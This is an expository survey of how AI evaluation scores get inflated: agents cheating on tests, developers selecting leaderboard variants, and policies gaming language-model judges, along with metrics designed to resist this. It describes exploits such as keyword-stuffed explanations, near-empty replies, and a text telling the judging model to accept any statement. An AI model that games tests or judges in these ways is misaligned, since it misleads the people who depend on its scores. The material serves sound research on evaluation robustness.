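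A fixed rule for scoring runs that involve cheating would make scores easier to compare, but they would still depend on whether evaluators notice the cheating and how they word their instructions. Under METR's usual rule, a run counts as a success if the evaluator misses the cheating, so a model that cheats less conspicuously will get a longer time horizon. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators could apply the same rule to the same model and get different results because one gave clearer instructions. To reduce such differences, CAISI recommends that evaluators set clear rules in their prompts and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. To interpret a score, readers would also need to know how many runs involved cheating and how the score changes under each rule.

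### Choosing the best of many measurements

A developer can raise a published score without any of its models cheating, most easily by testing several models in private and choosing which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, which turns users' votes into scores. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

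Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Chance differences in who votes and what they ask give the measured scores a standard deviation of 10. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured score will average 1,200 + 1.54 × 10, or about 1,215.

| Equally good variants tested | Average of the best measured score |
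|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 3 | 1,208 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Fifteen points correspond to winning about 52 per cent of votes against an equal opponent. Few users would notice that difference, but it can matter a great deal on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. To measure the effect of chance, they submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

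LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score. If they are 95 per cent intervals, that suggests a standard deviation of about 11, which makes a gap of 17 points unremarkable. But this noise is why choosing the higher of two scores inflates the result.

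The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for ten variants in a summary of their findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the spread of the simulated scores had been chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 11 points for 50 equal variants if the standard deviation is about 5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how widely the scores vary.

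Part of that variation may reflect real differences in quality. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and private testing can do that. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10, the same as the measurement error. The best measured score then averages about 22 points above the mean, of which 11 points are real and 11 are luck. The developer has chosen a better model, but the published score overstates its advantage.

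New votes reduce the inflation. If a variant's score is 15 points too high after 3,000 votes, it will be about 8 points too high after another 3,000 votes following release, and about 1.5 points too high after 27,000 new votes. If the site discarded the old votes, this part of the inflation would disappear immediately.

Besides the advantage of selection, frequent testing gives developers conversations from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data. As its share of the training mixture rose from 0 to 70 per cent, the win rate on Arena-Hard increased from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain does not show what would happen with human voters. Although rankings on Arena-Hard and Arena correlate at 98.6 per cent,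 the objection is fair, because giving the same reply to every question had already earned a high score on Arena-Hard, and such a score therefore need not mean that people would like the answers.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers had submitted models to the leaderboard on behalf of Cohere, an AI company, and LMArena was defending its own site.

They also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. A policy passage that Willison (2024) quoted that April already let developers test unreleased models anonymously, but it did not mention testing several variants and choosing among them. LMArena said that every developer could do this and promised to say so explicitly.

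### What the leaderboard changed

In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered on the leaderboard turned out to differ from the one it released. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). New votes would not have corrected this mismatch, because users may really have preferred the customised version, even though they could not download it.

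The site, now called Arena, has since made several changes:

- In July 2025, it strengthened its filters against repeated prompts and prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.
- By September 2025, LMArena was labelling the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until it had enough new votes. Its policy also stated that all developers could test several variants.
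- By April 2026, developers who wanted a score before public release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* provides for removing a model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

Arena has not adopted two of the researchers' main recommendations, which were to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed several variants with no fixed limit, and included a promise to share the results of unreleased models privately. The "preliminary" label indicates that a score may be inflated, but not how many variants the developer tried.

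### Who searches and what they know

A developer testing variants is doing best-of-*n* selection with whole models instead of single answers. Training against a judge and cheating on tests are also searches for a high score, but each works differently.

| | Policy trained on a judge | Agent facing tests | Developer on a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what searches | The training procedure | The agent, during the task | The developer, between releases |
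| What is known about the metric | Only the scores, unless the prompt includes the criteria | Often the tests and the results of earlier attempts | Private scores and some of the users' conversations |
| Size of the search | Thousands of answers or more | A few attempts at each task | A few variants, or a few dozen |
| What can inflate the score | The judge's mistakes | Gaps in the tests or access to the scorer | Chance and voters' tastes |

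An agent can read the tests and work out what will pass, so it can find an exploit in a few attempts, whereas training finds exploits by trial and error. METR suspects that the two combined when o3 was evaluated, with the model using behaviour it had learned in training. A developer can benefit from chance without any exploit by testing enough variants and choosing which score to publish.

Human voters do not make the mistakes peculiar to an automatic judge, but choosing the variant with the highest score can still favour a lucky one. Even if every voter recognised quality perfectly, a score based on a limited number of votes would vary by chance, because some users would happen to ask questions that suited a particular variant. More votes reduce this variation, but not the effect of shared tastes such as the peer-review raters' preference for length.

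Exact tests don't depend on taste, and an agent can't change their results with a confident explanation. But they cover only part of what the user wants, and they run on software that an agent may be able to influence. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, notes that agents' ability to write and run code gives them many new, unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks. Better isolation can keep an agent from accessing the scorer, and hidden tests can keep it from reading the expected answers, but the tests would still miss some of what the user wants.

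Even a score based on what agents do can reward the wrong thing. Arena's leaderboard for agents includes a measure called "steerability", which originally considered only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that was right the first time earned none. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to include every turn it could assess, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October, it replaced another measure that had rewarded quick recovery from failed commands but gave no credit for avoiding failures. The replacement uses a language model to decide which commands failed, so part of the score now depends on that model's judgement.

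## Metrics that score shared information

Most of the judges described so far rated the quality of a text, and writers and policies could raise the rating without improving the text. Some researchers propose measuring instead how much a text reveals about another text that somebody else wrote independently on the same task. If two people have read a paper carefully, one person's review should help predict what the other's contains. Praise, padding and a confident tone should not help, because they fit any paper equally well.

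The second text is the reference. It can be imperfect, as long as its writer really did the task.

### Scoring rules and peer prediction

The proposal grew out of research on how to pay people to report honestly what they know. When the truth later becomes known, an evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty for the reviewer who doubted a proof. But nobody announces the true quality of a paper or a restaurant. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, trace the usual solution, peer prediction, to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. The evaluator uses one person's report to predict another's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

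Suppose half of all papers are good, and a careful reviewer judges a paper correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the first reviewer finds a paper good, the second will too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first finds it bad, the second will find it good with probability 0.32. The evaluator converts the first reviewer's report into a forecast that the second will say "good", using 0.68 for "good" and 0.32 for "bad", and penalises the first reviewer by the forecast's squared error. If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer who found the paper good expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for saying "bad", so honesty gives the lower expected penalty.

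A reviewer who calls every paper good earns even more if the other reviewer does the same. The forecast is then always 0.68, the second report is always "good", and the penalty is only 0.32², or about 0.10. In 2019, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck set out a framework that removes this reward by paying people for the mutual information between their reports. Two reviewers who call every paper good earn nothing, because neither report helps to predict the other.

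The original method also requires the evaluator to know how often reviewers agree. For simple reports, such as a choice between "good" and "bad", the evaluator can estimate this from many tasks, or ask people to predict how others will answer, as Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Neither approach works well for free text, because there are too many possible reviews. Lu and colleagues instead used language models, which can already estimate how probable one text is given another.

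### Why rewriting cannot add shared information

For a candidate *X* and a reference *Y*, mutual information compares how often each pair of texts occurs together with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ p(*x*,*y*) log[p(*x*,*y*) / (p(*x*)p(*y*))].

A second measure, based on total variation distance, adds up the differences between the same probabilities:

I_TV(*X*;*Y*) = ½ Σ |p(*x*,*y*) − p(*x*)p(*y*)|.

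Both are zero if the texts are unrelated. The second never exceeds 1, while the first has no upper limit.

The two honest reviewers both say "good" about 34 per cent of papers, compared with 25 per cent if their verdicts were unrelated. Adding up all four combinations of verdicts gives 0.066 by the first measure and 0.18 by the second. If one reviewer replaces a random half of their own verdicts with coin tosses, the totals fall to 0.016 and 0.09.

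The data-processing inequality is the general rule behind this fall. If somebody turns *X* into a new text *X*′ without any further access to *Y* or the task, then

I(*X*′;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*),

and the same holds for the total variation measure. Anything that *X*′ reveals about the reference must have come from *X*. Shared information cannot rise in this way, but it need not fall either. A reviewer who reverses every verdict leaves both measures unchanged, since a reader who knew about the habit could simply reverse them back.

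Nobody can calculate the true value for real texts, because nobody knows the probability of every possible pair. A metric can only estimate it, so Xu and colleagues derive a limit that allows for error. Suppose the metric's average score is within ε of the true shared information, both for the original texts and for every manipulated version of them. Then

average score after manipulation
≤ true information after manipulation + ε
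≤ true information before manipulation + ε
≤ average score before manipulation + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on error, and the middle step uses the data-processing inequality. If ε is 0.05 and honest texts average 0.60, no rewriting can raise the average above 0.70. The 2ε limit on gains applies to averages over many tasks, so a single text can still exceed it by luck.

### Four estimates

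Lu and colleagues' mechanism, GPPM, scores a candidate by the log probability that a language model assigns to the reference given the candidate. This is a proper scoring rule. One version multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens, and another breaks the reference into statements and uses a model to estimate how well the candidate supports each.

GEM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts what the model could predict without the candidate:

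score = log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y*).

Suppose the reference has three tokens. Without the candidate, the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.01. With the candidate, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. The score is the log of the second product minus the log of the first, which is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The subtraction matters when references differ, because a short or bland reference is easy to predict whatever the candidate contains.

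A text is also easier for a language model to predict when it follows another in the same style. To reduce this effect, a second model first summarises both texts in a standard style. On the student reviews in the 2024 study, this step raised GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43. A variant, GEM-S, gives the model a synopsis of the task, such as the paper's abstract, in both parts of the calculation. The score then counts only what the candidate adds to the synopsis, and the correlation rose to 0.48.

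The synopsis made the most difference for reviews written from the abstract alone, which the GPT-4o judge had rated higher than human reviews. GEM scored them 0.19 standard deviations below human reviews, and GEM-S scored them 0.57 below.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) introduces TVD-MI. A language model compares pairs of texts and accepts those it judges to come from the same task. The score is the share of matched pairs it accepts minus the share of unrelated pairs it accepts. If it accepts 90 of 100 matched pairs and 20 of 100 unrelated ones, the score is 0.70. The score estimates the total variation measure and works with any commercial model, whereas GEM needs token probabilities that some companies do not provide.

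The statement-level metric of 2026 compares texts in more detail. A language model breaks each reference into single statements and checks whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements in the candidate's own reference minus the share in an unrelated one. Xu and colleagues used four unrelated references for each candidate and averaged the results.

Suppose a review supports 8 of the 10 statements in another review of the same paper and 1 of the 10 statements in a review of a different paper. Its score is the difference, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the reviewer then adds generic remarks, such as that the experiments could be more extensive, and the counts rise to 9 and 3, the score falls to 0.6, because such remarks tend to match the unrelated review too.

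The score depends on the choice of unrelated reference. If the paper is about image recognition and the unrelated one is about robotics, a stock remark about image datasets might bring the counts to 9 and 1, raising the score to 0.8. Less of this padding would raise the score if the unrelated reference were on a similar topic. Xu and colleagues drew unrelated references from the same class or subject for some datasets, but from the whole set of papers for the ICLR reviews.

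TVD-MI and the statement-level metric have a further safeguard, because their average score cannot exceed the true shared information even if the model answers badly. A manipulation can therefore raise the score by no more than the amount by which the metric underrated the original texts. If the originals share 0.9 with their references but score only 0.7, rewriting can add at most 0.2, perhaps by making existing points easier to recognise.

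A constant reply, like the one that beat real systems on three benchmarks, would average zero on both metrics because it would match its own references and unrelated ones equally often, even if it made the model accept everything. GEM does not subtract a score for an unrelated reference, so filler that makes reviews in general easier to predict can raise a GEM score.

### Results on the 2026 tests

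Xu and colleagues put three of the four metrics through the same tests as the judges. The table includes Claude Haiku 4.5 as an ordinary judge because it also answered the questions for TVD-MI and the statement-level metric.

| Metric | ρ, larger set of student reviews | ρ, smaller set of student reviews | ρ, news summaries | ρ, medical answers | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
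|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 7 | 5 |
| GPPM, statement version | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 | – | – |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 20 | 5 |

None of the 30 manipulations significantly raised the statement-level score, and the metric missed fewer degradations than any judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were far easier to inflate when it served as an ordinary judge, so the resistance comes from the metric's design.

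However, the statement-level metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.09 to 0.26 lower than that of the same model used as a judge. On news summaries, even BERTScore did better, at 0.25. A correlation of 0.2 is too weak to rank individual texts reliably, though averages over many texts may still rank systems well. In the 2024 study, average GEM scores tended to be higher for larger models than for smaller ones from the same family.

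A metric designed to measure shared information is not guaranteed to give a useful score. Xu and colleagues tried 12 designs, which combined the two information measures with different ways of estimating them and different units of text. On the smaller set of student reviews, the designs' correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.40 to 0.48. The researchers used these correlations to choose designs for the other tests, so the published correlations of the chosen designs may be slightly too high.

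Five of GEM's seven failures were on the ICLR reviews, where every manipulation except filler raised its score. The increases were small. Rephrasing added 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 0.17 when GPT-5-mini was. GEM had resisted rephrasing in 2024, but the newer instructions also let the rewriting model reorganise the review. Xu and colleagues think this made the reviews easier to match with their references.

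TVD-MI rewards a text for revealing which task it belongs to, so it easily detected reviews of the wrong paper. Its average score fell by 9 standard deviations when the researchers swapped the ICLR reviews. But a text can reveal its task without containing much else. Drastically shortening texts did not lower the score on five of the seven datasets, and it raised the score by 0.19 standard deviations on news summaries and by 0.34 on medical answers. Reversing the reviewer's verdict also made no significant difference on two of the three sets of reviews, since a review is just as clearly about the same paper whether it recommends rejection or acceptance.

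The statement-level metric detects these changes because each statement in the reference is a separate question. On the larger set of student reviews, its score fell by 0.84 standard deviations when the verdict was reversed, compared with 0.21 for TVD-MI. The three degradations it missed were all surface reports, on news summaries, long answers and medical answers, and these may not have been worse than the originals. Its scores for them did not rise significantly, unlike those of many of the judges.

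Noise also helped TVD-MI pass every manipulation test. Filler raised its scores on news summaries by 0.12 standard deviations, but it passed because the margin of error was 0.13. GEM failed on a rise of 0.07 because its margin was only 0.05. The statement-level metric is usually less noisy than TVD-MI, so its passes are more convincing. On the larger set of student reviews, for example, its largest rise was 0.05, with a margin of 0.06.

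### Detecting unfaithful texts under attack

Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews to test whether TVD-MI could separate faithful from unfaithful work without a correct answer for comparison. For each task, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions following different instructions. Some instructions asked for accurate work, others for a change of style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini also served as the metric's reader and as an ordinary judge.

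The area under the curve (AUC) here is the probability that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic text. Chance is 0.5. On translations and summaries, TVD-MI had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.77, and a judge that could see the source had one between 0.65 and 0.74. On peer reviews, the AUC was only 0.54 for TVD-MI and 0.48 for the judge.

The researchers then altered the surface of all the texts in one dataset, summaries of stories from the website Reddit.

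| Alteration | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, GPPM | AUC, judge with source | Change in TVD-MI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.66 | – |
| Switch the case of every fifth letter | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.07 |
| Remove formatting and add short tags | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| Add a fixed string of Xs | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.03 |
| Insert short codes at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | +0.11 |

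TVD-MI remained the best detector throughout, but three of the four alterations significantly raised its scores, so it would have failed those manipulation tests. The judge's scores stayed the same or fell. A metric can therefore resist inflation but lose its ability to tell good texts from bad, or the reverse. A developer who only compares texts with the same alterations can tolerate some inflation, but training would reward a policy for producing it.

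These results come from a single dataset and a fairly weak model. Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the unaltered test with Llama 3.3 70B on two datasets, and on both, the judge that could see the source separated good-faith writers from problematic ones better than TVD-MI did. Asking about shared information may help most when the model is a poor judge or the source is unavailable.

They also offer a theoretical reason to prefer a bounded measure. Suppose a method sees *N* pairs of texts, knows nothing else about how texts are distributed, and states an amount of shared information that it is confident the true value exceeds. Their theorem limits how large that amount can be. With *M* = 2*kN*², the limits are

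1 − 1/*M* for the total variation measure, and

log *M* for ordinary mutual information.

The method can exceed these limits only with probability 1/*k* plus its own permitted error rate. For *k* = 20 and *N* = 1,000 pairs, *M* is 40 million, so the first limit is almost 1, the highest possible value, and the second is about 17.5. Doubling the second limit to 35 would take about 6.3 million pairs. Long texts could share far more information than that, but no sample of realistic size could confirm it.

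In the proof, an opponent replaces the true distribution of texts with one that has far fewer possible texts but almost always produces similar samples. Neither limit guarantees that a method will come close to it. The theorem also excludes prior knowledge of language, which GEM and GPPM rely on, so it supports choosing a bounded measure but does not prove that TVD-MI works better in practice.

Comparing every text with every other takes a lot of computation, since 30 texts on one task require 870 ordered comparisons. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, found that about a third of the data reproduced the ranking of 30 writers almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3 70B changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.87.

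### Premises that can fail

The candidate and the reference should be connected only through the task. A policy that has seen the reference during training can score highly by repeating it. A subtler problem arises when language models write both the references and the candidates. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that if all the reviews came from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. Robertson and Koyejo's results on peer reviews are consistent with this concern. Nearly all their reviews came from GPT-4o-mini, and TVD-MI gave that model's low-effort reviews an average of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for reviews by real reviewers.

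The data-processing inequality applies only to rewriting, so it does not limit what kind of new information a writer can add by going back to the paper. Suppose two reviewers agree to list the number of tables, the length of the bibliography and eight similar facts. Each review supports all ten statements in the other and none in a review of a different paper, so both score 1.0, while honest reviewers might score 0.7. Lu and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of peer grading by Gao and co-authors, in which everyone using the same low-effort shortcut was a stable outcome, and no alternative was better for everyone.

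When references come from honest humans, a writer has nobody to collude with but can still guess what the references usually mention. Most reviews summarise the paper's method and repeat the limitations its authors admit. In the 2024 study, several large models scored above the human reviewers on both GEM and GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Conditioning on a synopsis can remove credit for material in the synopsis, but not for other predictable material. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test writers who deliberately maximise overlap.

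Nobody knows how large ε is in practice. The general bound requires ε to be small for every manipulation, including those that produce text unlike the model's usual input, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may not be. Their 2024 proof for GEM requires accurate probabilities only when the model is given the more informative texts, because under a proper scoring rule a mistaken forecast can only lower the average score. This requirement is weaker but still demanding, since small errors on each token add up over a long review.

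Shared information can also differ from quality because people often make the same mistake. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania assume that it is because it is a big, famous city, and a metric that rewards agreement will reward that wrong answer. A candidate that corrects an error in the reference loses credit for the point. This will happen more often as models become more capable than the people who write references. Xu and colleagues suggest using panels of experts or critiques to build better references.

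The statement-level metric may not penalise false additions, because it checks whether the candidate supports the reference's statements but not whether the candidate's other claims are true. A medical answer that covers nine of ten reference points and adds five invented ones can score as well as the same answer without them, unless the invented points contradict the reference or support an unrelated reference. The rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues had a similar gap, and policies trained on them wrote longer answers with more errors.

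Something like this happened with Robertson and Koyejo's news summaries. TVD-MI gave human summaries an average of 0.64 and summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy 0.62, since the hints did not hide which article was being summarised. It did much better with summaries that changed the facts, which averaged 0.37. The judge that could see the article did worse on the conspiracy summaries, scoring them 0.70 and the human summaries only 0.23. Robertson and Koyejo describe TVD-MI as a signal to use alongside other judgements, and say it measures information shared with peers, not correctness.

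The 2026 tests also used fixed manipulations, but an opponent searching for weaknesses could exploit the gap between the true information and the score. For example, the opponent could submit a short text that names the paper and tells the model to accept any statement about it. This text would score low against unrelated references but might score high against the right one, even though it contains almost no review. The inequality allows this gain because the paper's name does reveal which reference is the right one.

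### Use as a training reward

Xu and colleagues suggest that metrics of this kind may make training rewards that are harder to hack, but they leave the experiment for future work. The example they cite is Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. Three small language models, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, answer a mathematics problem in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. For each earlier answer *a*, the model that wrote it calculates

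*r* = log p(last answer | problem, *a*) − log p(last answer | problem),

which is GEM's formula with the problem included in both terms.

Each model then trains on its own answer. The update is weighted by 1/(1 + e^(*r*/3)), so an answer that did nothing to help predict the last one (*r* = 0) gets a weight of 0.5, and one with *r* = 6 gets 0.12. After five rounds, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, although the models were given no correct answers to learn from. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and majority voting do not explain the gains.

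This does not show whether a policy would game the metric. A higher *r* leads to a smaller update, so training does not push the models to raise it. The reference is also not independent of the candidates, because the last model reads them before writing it. It is unclear why the weighting helps, since it trains each model hardest on the answers that were least predictive of the final one.

A direct test would train a policy with the statement-level score as its reward and have people check its answers throughout. The policy would read the task before writing each answer, so the data-processing inequality would not prevent it from learning to include whatever references usually mention. That might make its answers more complete or only add predictable detail. The checkers would also have to look for false claims that do not affect the score.

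## Ways to make an ordinary judge harder to game

Developers who keep an ordinary judge can change how they build it or use its scores. Correcting for length, training the judge on past exploits and tightening its rubric remove known weaknesses. Panels of judges, exact checks and limits on how far training may move a policy can also reduce the harm from exploits that nobody has found yet. Training can produce exploits that the judge's developers did not anticipate, so a judge used as a training target usually needs both kinds of protection.

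### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the benchmarks that the constant reply beat, corrects for its judge's preference for long answers after the judge has given its verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the method. They fit a regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline model's as

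logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model term represents the difference between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off when the difference is large.

The adjusted win rate is the average predicted probability of a win across the 805 instructions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55 per cent, and the adjusted one is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent.

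Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise to 64.3 per cent when it was asked for detail. The corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

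However, the correction creates a new exploit. A developer can keep a model's best answers and cut all the others to a few characters. The regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win often at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the adjusted one was 25.9 per cent. Penalising large length effects in the regression reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2 per cent, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

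The method also needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression can show that the model and length terms add up to 0.2, but not how much each contributes.

Chatbot Arena uses a similar correction for human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression behind the scores. After this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), after newer models had begun to sound more emotional.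 Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 per cent of the time.

Such corrections cover only features that someone has thought to measure. They can also remove credit for real quality because, as Li and colleagues note, a worked explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

### Training the judge on known exploits

Developers can also train a judge to reject an exploit. After near-empty replies ruined their training run, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it as incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

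In testing, the new judge accepted almost none of the ten near-empty replies, although none of them was among the added examples. It still agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.90. A judge built from the same model with only the ordinary examples accepted one of the ten replies about 11 per cent of the time on open-ended questions.

The judge therefore learned to reject similar replies too, but all the added examples were openings without an answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend testing other patterns, such as phrases that suggest the writer has checked the work. The added examples would not obviously help a judge reject a complete, fluent solution that contains a mistake.

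### Tighter rubrics and fixed rules

A more precise rubric may make a lenient judge harder to game, but the evidence is mixed. Better rubrics delayed overoptimisation in the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues' policies still gamed a judge that had detailed rubrics, and Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found little benefit from rewriting rubrics.

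Wahi spent several months running automatic prompt searches on contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. In one case, a judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, and the search arrived at a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

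Wahi separately tried to improve a judge that rated the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores, and its average error in points.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
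| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than asking it to judge differently. The evidence for this as a general rule is weak, because agreement rose by only three directories from the first round to the last, and each prompt was run only once. People scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi measured only agreement in these rounds, so the results do not show whether the last prompt was harder to game.

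Wahi's main recommendation is to let fixed rules overrule the judge. In the resulting system, one model proposes a change to a prompt and another reviews it. Before the review, a program rejects any change that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or breaks the output format. If the reviewer approves the change, the program applies it, reruns the tests and reverses it if the pass rate falls. In about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these lowered the pass rate after the reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

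The rule about output format exists because a change to a prompt once made an agent return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program expected a different format and crashed. In another case, the search replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the broken prompt.

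However, these rules would probably not have stopped the keyword exploit. The added passage broke none of them and raised the pass rate. It would also have raised the rate on new cases marked by the same judge. To detect the exploit, a developer needs a separate measure, such as how many faulty clauses the agent finds.

### Combining judges

An output that deceives one judge may not deceive another, so developers often combine several. If four judges make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the error. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between the judges does not reveal it.

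In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining made better ensembles than those that differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because they shared fewer errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the verdicts of several models first became more accurate at school arithmetic. Its accuracy later fell while the combined reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

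Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's mistakes can mislead judges that played no part in its training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each arithmetic problem and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer with little reasoning. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, up from 72 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

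The gap between the two cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When about 80 per cent were wrong, the gap reached 74 points. When the model could reason at length, 84 per cent of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was 9 points. A policy that already gets most problems right leaves much less room for this kind of gaming.

Zhou then had other judges mark the same answers. The figures are for one of the three training runs.

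| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

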